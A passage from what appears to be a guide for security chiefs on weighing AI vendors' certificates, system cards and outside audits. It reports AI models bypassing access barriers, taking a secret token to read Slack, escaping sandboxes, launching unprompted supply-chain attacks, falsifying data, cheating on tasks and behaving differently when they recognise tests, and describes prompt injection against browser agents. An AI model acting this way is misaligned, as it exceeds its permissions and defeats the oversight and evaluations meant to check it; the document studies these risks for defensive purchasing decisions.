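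These numbers support faster repairs more strongly than they support any particular AI product. Most of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon examined used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing examples that did the same job, and less than 2.5% involved uncommon ones. Attackers were mostly using familiar methods faster, and established defences still work against those. The data end in October 2025, however, so they may understate what attackers can do with newer models. Verizon's figures also show companies struggling to fix the flaws they already know about. A model that found more flaws would lengthen the backlog unless the company also fixed them faster. A model that wrote and tested the fixes might help a lot, but it would need access to source code, and perhaps to live systems, so the CISO would again have to decide how much authority to grant it.

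A company that refuses to use AI may also lose business. Gartner (2026) reported that competitive displacement by AI and miscalculation of AI strategy had both entered the top five in a November ranking of emerging risks, so companies seem as worried about adopting AI badly as about adopting it late. The measured benefits are modest so far. Sridhar cites a McKinsey survey in which about 37% of organisations could attribute any effect on operating profit to AI, and 6% reported an effect of 5% or more.

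The argument from refusal is best read as an argument for providing an approved tool. A programmer who pastes code into a personal chatbot needs a business account for a similar chatbot, with acceptable terms on storage and training. Verizon's figures contain no evidence that the programmer also needs an agent that can change production systems. A CISO can offer the business account and still refuse the agent, and companies shouldn't approve agents just because chatbots are popular.

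### Refusing some uses for now

Gartner most clearly rejects AI browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. These browsers have an AI sidebar that can summarise the page on screen, and an agent that can move between sites, fill in forms and buy things. In its December 2025 report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, Gartner said that CISOs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*).

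Some of Gartner's reasons are about data, because the sidebar often sends open tabs, browsing history and page content to the vendor's servers. Others are about what the agent might do. It might book the wrong flight, or a phishing site might trick it into giving up an employee's password. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists another reason, which is that employees could have the browser complete their security training for them. The products are also immature. Xu (2026), in *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由*, the Japanese edition of a Gartner article, notes that a serious flaw in Atlas, which could have let outsiders into users' accounts, became known within days of the browser's release.

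A browser agent also breaks the privilege rule almost by design, because it reads pages written by strangers while the employee is logged in to email, payroll and other accounts, and it can act on what it reads. If David C is right about prompt injection, this is close to the worst place to put a language model. A CISO who accepts the argument for limits has good reason to refuse these browsers until someone can impose them.

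Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) objects that a blanket ban is futile because the technology has already spread throughout the enterprise. The boundary of a ban is certainly hard to draw. Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, the English version of Gartner's article, says that Microsoft Edge would be an attractive option for companies already using Microsoft 365 if it gained more agentic functions. That is sensible for data handling, since Microsoft already holds their data, but a familiar vendor doesn't make an agent harder to trick.

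A company would do better to prohibit a combination of powers than a category of product. It could ban any agent that reads the open web, has access to employees' logged-in accounts and acts without asking for approval. That rule would cover Comet today, and it would cover an ordinary browser if its next update added the same features. It would still allow a sidebar that summarises public pages.

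Gartner always meant the refusal to be temporary. The article advises companies to pilot these browsers once they become more secure, with staff who understand AI and on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Blocking AI browsers is not among the five actions that Gartner recommended to CISOs in October 2026, according to IT-Online, but the omission doesn't mean Gartner has withdrawn the advice. Gartner does not oppose AI in general. A few months before the browser report, its analysts Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne (2025) wrote in *CISO Edge* that most AI security risks need no new set of controls and that CISOs should extend the governance they already have.

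Vendors have since released controls for AI browsers. *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) lists CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Microsoft and Google among the companies that have taken steps on AI and agent security in the browser. LayerX Security sells a product that it says can tell an agent's actions from a person's and keep agents away from sensitive sites. Gartner asked for proven safeguards, though, and a product launch doesn't prove that the product works. LayerX also claims that other security tools can't tell who did what in an AI browser, which is a fairly good argument for blocking AI browsers at any company without an effective remedy.

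### Where the positions meet

None of these arguments gives a CISO reason to reject a ticket assistant that only writes summaries, under a business contract with acceptable data terms, or supports letting it lock accounts based on the contents of an email. Even the companies that argue against bans sell ways to restrict what AI can access.

The main disagreement is over whether good evidence about a model should ever persuade a customer to loosen the limits on it. An example with invented numbers shows where it could. Suppose attackers send the ticket queue 100 emails with hidden instructions each week, and 1% of them work. That makes about 52 successful attacks a year, and a better model that resists all but 0.1% would reduce them to about five. If the assistant only writes summaries that analysts check, either number is tolerable. If it can reset an administrator's password, five is far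 too many. The better model matters most between these extremes, such as when the assistant sets priorities and analysts check a sample of the tickets it marks "low". In that case, 52 buried alerts a year might be unacceptable, but five might be tolerable.

The calculation makes the model look better than it is, because real attackers rephrase a failed attempt and try again. But it suggests that a company should set limits first, then use evidence about the model to decide how far to relax them, without going further than it could survive if it were wrong.

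New findings could shift each position.

| Position | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Put limits outside the model | New models keep falling for hidden instructions | Agents repeatedly escape from well-built limits, or developers find a reliable way to separate instructions from data |
| Rely on outside audits | Audited developers have fewer serious incidents than others | A developer has a serious failure soon after a clean audit |
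| Count the cost of refusal | Use of personal accounts falls sharply once staff have an approved tool | It stays high whatever the company offers |
| Refuse some uses for now | Companies that allowed AI browsers suffer serious losses | Independent tests show that the new browser controls stop most attacks |

Most of these findings depend on developers, auditors or researchers. The exception is the effect of an approved tool, which a company can measure itself. It can count the work devices that connect to AI services through personal accounts before it introduces the tool, and count them again a few months later.

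## What do a vendor's certificates and system cards prove?

Vendors publish much of their evidence before anyone asks. OpenAI and Anthropic each list their security certificates on a web page called a "trust centre". Both also publish system cards, which are their own reports on a model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and known faults. A CISO vetting the ticket assistant could gather a lot of this material in an afternoon. Most of it would cover how the vendor handles data and secures its computers, and much less would help anyone judge whether the assistant will rank a live intrusion as routine.

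### What each document covers

The documents differ most in who did the checking and what they looked at. The last column refers to the five claims about data protection, the vendor's own security, staying within scope, hostile input, and remaining available and unchanged.

| Document | Who produces it | What they examine | Period | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | An independent accounting firm | Whether the vendor's stated controls worked in practice | Usually three to 12 months | Data protection, vendor security, sometimes availability |
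| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | How the vendor manages information security | Three years, with yearly checks | Vendor security, and data protection in part |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the vendor manages its AI work | Three years, with yearly checks | Scope, but only indirectly |
| Entry in STAR for AI, based on the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | The vendor at the lowest level, with outside checks above it | The vendor's controls, set against a standard list for AI services | The date of the entry | Data protection and vendor security |
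| FedRAMP authorisation | An independent assessor and the US government | One defined cloud service, set against federal security requirements | An assessment, then regular updates | Data protection and vendor security |
| Penetration-test summary | Testers whom the vendor hires | Whether they can break into the systems on an agreed list | Days or weeks | Vendor security, and hostile input if the list includes the model |
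| Published safety framework | The vendor | Nothing, because it is a statement of what the vendor intends to do | Until the vendor revises it | None directly |
| System card | The vendor, often with some outside testers | One model, mostly before release | Usually the weeks before release | Scope and hostile input |

For the first two claims, the SOC 2 Type II report is usually the most useful. Suppose the vendor states that its staff need a manager's approval to open stored customer text. The accountants pick some occasions on which staff opened it and look for the approvals. They list any exceptions they find, and a CISO should read that list before the favourable opinion at the front. They also list the controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. (A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date.)

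ISO auditors examine a management system, meaning the policies, assigned duties, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. The auditor might confirm that the vendor assesses each model's risks before release and records who approved it. Even if the vendor does all of this conscientiously and the auditor finds that it documented the risk of prompt injection, its model could still follow instructions hidden in white text in a phishing email, because nobody has a complete fix for such attacks.

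RockCyber's buyers' guide, *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), calls this the compliance trap, in which a vendor offers a framework's name as if it were proof. The guide is right about model behaviour but slightly undervalues the certificate, because a vendor that has named someone to investigate complaints about its models is easier to deal with when the ticket assistant starts misranking alerts.

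The other security documents each need one check. A CISO should check which level of STAR for AI the vendor has reached, because at the lowest level the vendor assesses itself. For a FedRAMP authorisation, the CISO should check that it covers the edition on offer, since it may cover only a government edition. For a penetration test, the CISO should check the scope, since the tester may have examined the vendor's website without testing how the model responds to a malicious email.

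Certificates also leave out much of how a laboratory governs itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. They also found that findings about a model's behaviour become outdated faster than findings about access controls and logging, because attackers' techniques and the models themselves keep changing. They cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a 12-month SOC 2 period could span three of them. Those changes would have little effect on a finding about who can open stored tickets, but would invalidate one about how well the model ranks them. RockCyber sensibly advises buyers to ask when the underlying evidence was gathered, since the date on the certificate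 can be much later.

### Certificates and the vendors' security record

A vendor with good certificates can still have a breach. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to analyse visits to its developer website. The attacker copied a dataset that included API users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said the attacker had obtained no prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details.

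The stolen data was modest, though a list of people who manage a company's AI account is useful to a phisher. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, which left customers uninformed for more than two weeks. How the attacker got in matters more to a CISO than what was stolen, because the attacker never had to enter OpenAI's own systems. An auditor who tested only those systems would have had nothing to report, so a CISO who reads a SOC 2 report should check which of the vendor's suppliers the auditors left out.

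In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents took administrator control of one of its clusters. A report on the 12 months to June could not have included this. Even a report covering July would mostly describe tests of controls designed to guard against human intruders and careless staff, unless the vendor had already added controls for its own models.

Neither event proves that anyone awarded a certificate wrongly, because auditors sample controls and don't promise that nothing will go wrong. Unlike a certificate, the security record can show how far an intruder got, how soon the vendor told its customers and what it changed afterwards. But the record is biased against vendors that search hard for incidents and publish them, since they look worse than vendors that do neither. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because it reviewed its old evaluation runs.

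### What a safety framework commits a vendor to

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and control catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It does not cover errors like misranked tickets. A CISO may still want to know how firmly the vendor has committed itself, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

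Researchers working mainly at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks for managing AI risk against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to an impossible standard.

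Some of the detailed scores bear on the 2026 incidents. Stelling and colleagues judged measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising them, without a clear justification.

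These scores measure written commitments. Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that its models are four times as safe as Cohere's, or that Anthropic does what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier paper that supplied the criteria. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in December 2025, so a CISO should check the frameworks for changes before quoting the scores.

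California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so the framework's wording matters legally, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise that the company "may consider" pausing is very hard to break, so customers gain little from it and a regulator would struggle to enforce it.

### Reading the GPT-6 Astra system card

System cards come closest to answering the questions that certificates leave open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released in September, is a good example because it includes a fair amount of bad news. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected results from a misconfigured health test, and another expanded the warnings about what the alignment tests can show. Anyone who relies on the card should keep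 a dated copy.

Unfavourable findings are the easiest to use because a vendor has little reason to invent them. OpenAI tested models on office tasks in which they hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The ticket assistant would meet such a barrier if it tried to open the login record. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that its system-level controls, which were off during the test, would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. The 19% rate is still a good reason to make sure that the assistant's account can't reach the record.

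The favourable findings need more care. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and planted a honeypot, a tempting target, outside each task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported rates of 48% and 0% on a test of this kind and told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". In the system card, published the same month, OpenAI warns that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test involved only two planted services and one unusual kind of task. The system card's more cautious account is the better one to copy into an approval.

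OpenAI's largest test was closer to ordinary work. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents and had Astra redo the last turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Its monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's results and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, with no sign that anyone had allowed this.

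Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. An engineering team that gave Astra 300 such tasks a day would see a flag about every five days. But OpenAI says the result is more useful for judging its internal risk than for directly measuring safety elsewhere, because customers' tasks differ from its own. The comparison between the two models probably applies to customers better than the rate does, since both models faced the same tasks.

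Most of these results come from tests that OpenAI designed, ran and scored, often with other OpenAI models as judges. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol judged how realistic the simulated coding sessions were. Automated judges make systematic mistakes. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic warned in November that a judge may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning, and that judges can favour models from their own company. The vendor also interprets its own results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards at length, objects strongly to how Anthropic handled one of its own autonomy thresholds.

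### What the vendor can't know about the customer

No vendor can test the ticket assistant that a particular company will build. OpenAI, for example, hasn't seen the company's tickets and doesn't know what instructions the company's engineers will write, what permissions they will grant or how closely the analysts will check the output.

Two results in the card show how much the setting matters. The first comes from tests in realistic office software, where OpenAI counted unwanted outcomes such as unapproved purchases. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%), though the difference may well be noise. OpenAI deliberately made these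 tasks treacherous, so the rates don't forecast how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

AISI obtained the other result in the same card by putting Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly put the internet out of bounds, it attacked them in two of 500. A sentence or two in the instructions therefore cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. This is encouraging for customers who write careful instructions, but it also means that neither rate applies to a configuration with different instructions. And two attacks in 500 runs are too many for a company to rely on instructions instead of closing the connection.

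The security company NeuralTrust notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5 also reports consistently better safety results with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website than through the bare API. Anthropic recommends that developers who use the API add comparable safeguards. That advice would apply to a company that builds its own ticket assistant, but the company might easily assume that the better results already apply to its assistant.

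The tests can also understate how safe a product is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, this one refused the smallest share of malicious requests from users of its agents. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so its commercial products may do better. For each figure, a CISO should ask the vendor which safeguards were on during the test and which of them will be on in the service the CISO's company is buying. The vendor can answer that precisely, unlike a question such as "Is the model safe?"

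### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may lead the model to behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, so tests can miss bad behaviour. Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

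Researchers look for evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought and in its internal activity. The chain of thought is the working that a model writes before it answers, where it sometimes remarks that the situation looks like a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, counted such remarks during three days of testing Astra, and OpenAI counted them in its simulated coding tasks. Internal activity can reveal awareness that the model never puts into words. Anthropic used this method for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, quotes the results.

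| Measurement | Latest model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests: the model remarks on being tested | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% at very high reasoning effort, 50.6% at maximum | GPT-5.5: 27.7% at very high effort |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks: the model remarks on being tested | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8%; original sessions, from several models: 0.76% |
| Anthropic's behavioural audits: internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% | Claude Opus 5.5: 36%; Claude Mythos 5.1: 35% |

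The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two vendors, but within each row the newest model has the highest rate. The gap between Apollo's figures and those from OpenAI's simulation also suggests that realistic material helps, since Astra seldom remarked on being tested when the task came from real work.

Awareness matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is less evidence on that. In its earlier card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also on LessWrong, describes a small outside experiment which suggests that this may no longer hold. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the tester added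 one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

If that result held generally, a tester whose set-up revealed that it was a test would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. But peralice calls the work very tentative, did it in a couple of days, and reports the comparison for only one environment and one added line, chosen as the most "telling" change from an earlier post. The result is a reason for vendors to run the same comparison on a large scale. According to cheema, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction in which awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. That criticism is fair, because a CISO can do very little with the 43% unless Anthropic also reports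 how the model behaved in the other 57%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its results look worse than they should. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but could not yet tell how far this influenced its attacks. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that no real systems were involved, the test overstates the danger. That would only partly excuse the attacks, because a model can get this wrong. Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation before it published malicious code on the real internet.

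A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. When a model passes a number of independent tests without a failure, statisticians put its highest plausible failure rate at about three divided by the number of tests, so a thousand clean runs suggest a rate below 0.3%. If the model recognised the test in half of those runs and the tester discards them, the remaining 500 suggest a rate below 0.6%, which is a tolerable loss of precision. But a tester can discard only the runs in which someone noticed that the model recognised the test. If it recognised the test every time without showing it, the thousand clean runs put no limit on its failure rate when it thinks the situation is real.

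Apollo similarly said that, given the high rates of awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

Test awareness may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute rates. When OpenAI removed every simulated coding task in which either model had remarked on being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer before the removal. Those tasks therefore don't explain Astra's advantage, although unspoken awareness in the remaining tasks still could.

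The November release of Mythos 5.2 leaves the same uncertainty. Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic may have largely trained the model not to escape, or the model may have become better at recognising a deliberately weakened sandbox. A CISO doesn't need to know which for an assistant that only writes summaries. For an agent that can run code, the 3.1% is a weak reason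 to loosen the sandbox, and even at face value it means about one escape in every 32 such scenarios.

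## What do outside assessors add?

In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-6 Astra looked far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test the same month by AISI, the British government's evaluator, Sol looked safer than Astra. Both results may well be right, but a CISO who read only the first would get a one-sided view of Astra. Outside assessors are useful mainly because they ask questions the vendor didn't. How far a customer can rely on their answers depends on what the vendor let them see and how much has changed since they looked.

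### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

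These rates count completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness. Astra's rate could be higher than Sol's even if both models started attacks equally often, as long as Astra finished more of them. The result therefore doesn't prove that Astra is more inclined than Sol to leave its task, though a completed attack could harm anyone who installed the tampered software either way.

AISI's result does not mean that a customer's Astra agent would attack somebody in 29% of its tasks. In AISI's other tests of Astra, with and without a ban on using the internet, such rates depended heavily on the instructions, and no customer's set-up will match AISI's. The released model may also differ from the version AISI tested, and OpenAI sells it with safeguards that AISI had switched off.

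It is harder to say how much those safeguards would help. The classifiers are meant to block dangerous requests, but nobody requested this attack. They might still detect malicious code as the model wrote it, but a test with the classifiers off can't show how often they would.

The finding does show that the underlying model can carry out such an attack, and sometimes does so unprompted when no filter intervenes. This doesn't matter for a ticket assistant that only writes summaries, because it cannot publish software. It matters more for a company that wants an Astra agent to maintain its code. The company can withhold the credentials for publishing packages, block the agent's internet access, and ask OpenAI whether the classifiers check the agent's actions or only the user's requests.

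### Outside testing before the embedded programmes

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the developers. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they were logged in to.

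That result is old, and the product has since changed. But CISOs need this type of finding most, because CAISI tested a finished product with its protections on. A tester who looked only for ordinary software flaws, or only for hijacking, would probably have judged the product safer than it was.

Developers also use private evaluators to test models before release, and publish a summary in the system card. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as ones that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about critical capabilities and safeguards. They are useful, but the developer still chooses the claims.

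Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how narrow an assessor's conclusion can be. Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share. The 9 July 2026 entry in Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines", which included recent OpenAI models. A day earlier, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on Sol, had got onto the internet on their way to Hugging Face. Apollo's conclusion could still be correct, since it compared Sol with other models and covered only one kind of misbehaviour, but a CISO who read it as a general clearance would have been badly misled.

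Evaluators also have to keep their tests secret from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind staff who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried a similar arrangement using secure hardware, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

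### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two outside reports can look alike even if one team spent three weeks using a public interface and the other spent a year inside the company. AVERI, an institute run by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference clear. These are unrelated to the Authenticator Assurance Levels used in identity management, which have the same initials.

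| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system's outputs, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the developer says | Three weeks of tests found no sign of a particular danger |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the developer isn't actively deceiving anyone | The developer's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules for this product |
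| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, all relevant decisions, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The developer has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Very little | The developer is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them |

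Suppose the vendor of the ticket assistant claims that its model resists instructions hidden in emails. An AAL-1 auditor would send the model a few thousand hostile emails and count how many worked, but would accept the vendor's word that this was the version on sale. An AAL-2 auditor would check that it was the same version, rerun some of the vendor's own tests and ask staff whether anyone had left out bad results. An AAL-3 auditor would stay on to audit the next version and could examine any of the company's other models. An AAL-4 audit would have to be reliable even if the vendor had doctored its logs.

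The assurance level measures confidence in an audit's conclusion, not whether the conclusion is favourable. An auditor could conclude with very high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. If a vendor advertises "an AAL-2 audit" without giving its findings, customers learn only how rigorous the audit was.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the peak of current practice, as a minimum for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The early 2027 date for AAL-3 now looks optimistic. AAL-3 requires that assessors have the authority to examine anything in the company, and in December 2026 OpenAI and one of its assessors were still arguing in public about how much the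 assessor could see.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Few companies buying a ticket assistant could pay even the lowest price, so the developer usually pays or nobody does. Brundage and colleagues would forbid developers from paying for audits at AAL-3 and above.

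### Why a result expires

An auditor's finding can become out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose an auditor tests the vendor's model in March and finds its filters catch nearly all hidden instructions. In April the vendor relaxes a filter because customers complain that it blocks legitimate emails. The model's parameters haven't changed, but the March finding no longer describes the product. New system instructions, a memory feature or a rule that sends some requests to a cheaper model could have the same effect.

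The finding may also never have applied to the version of the model a customer uses. Developers keep many versions, including previews for partners and variants for particular customers, so an auditor can correctly report that the main product is well controlled while a customer uses a riskier version.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. They suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, examining each new model when the developer releases it, and monitoring the live service's behaviour continuously. They also propose that findings lapse automatically, which would require each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it covers. There is no agreement yet on how large a change in these must be for a finding to lapse.

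A customer can apply the same idea without waiting for such certificates. When an approval cites an outside finding, the CISO's staff can note the date, the version tested and the safeguards that were on. AISI's Astra result would carry the note "pre-release, cyber classifiers off", so that no one quotes the 29.2% as a result for the released product.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside the laboratory, with access to internal models, data or staff. After the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one from another research organisation investigate on site. They had six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they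 rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

The new programme gives assessors more time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes many of their terms on his blog, thezvi. METR's main assignment concerns reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

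| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
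| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and their transcripts | A report on released models only, after any redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help fix unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, which OpenAI calls "deep access" | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

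The publication terms determine how much customers learn from an outside assessment. Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control. OpenAI approves the participating staff and can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. The public version would therefore omit results about a model like the unreleased one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

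Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights matter a lot to customers, who can treat a refused request as a reason for caution.

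Transluce's report may be the most useful of the four for a CISO. OpenAI's system cards include many results from its alignment tests, and Transluce is examining whether those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If it finds the tests inadequate, the favourable results in every card that relies on them will be weaker evidence. Apollo's work on internal use bears only indirectly on whether one of OpenAI's own models could access customers' data.

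Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but a customer shouldn't count it as independent evidence about them.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI also hasn't asked any of them to test whether a customer's assistant follows instructions in a phishing email.

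### The argument over "employee-like access"

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says the pilots fall well short of this. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, she says that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

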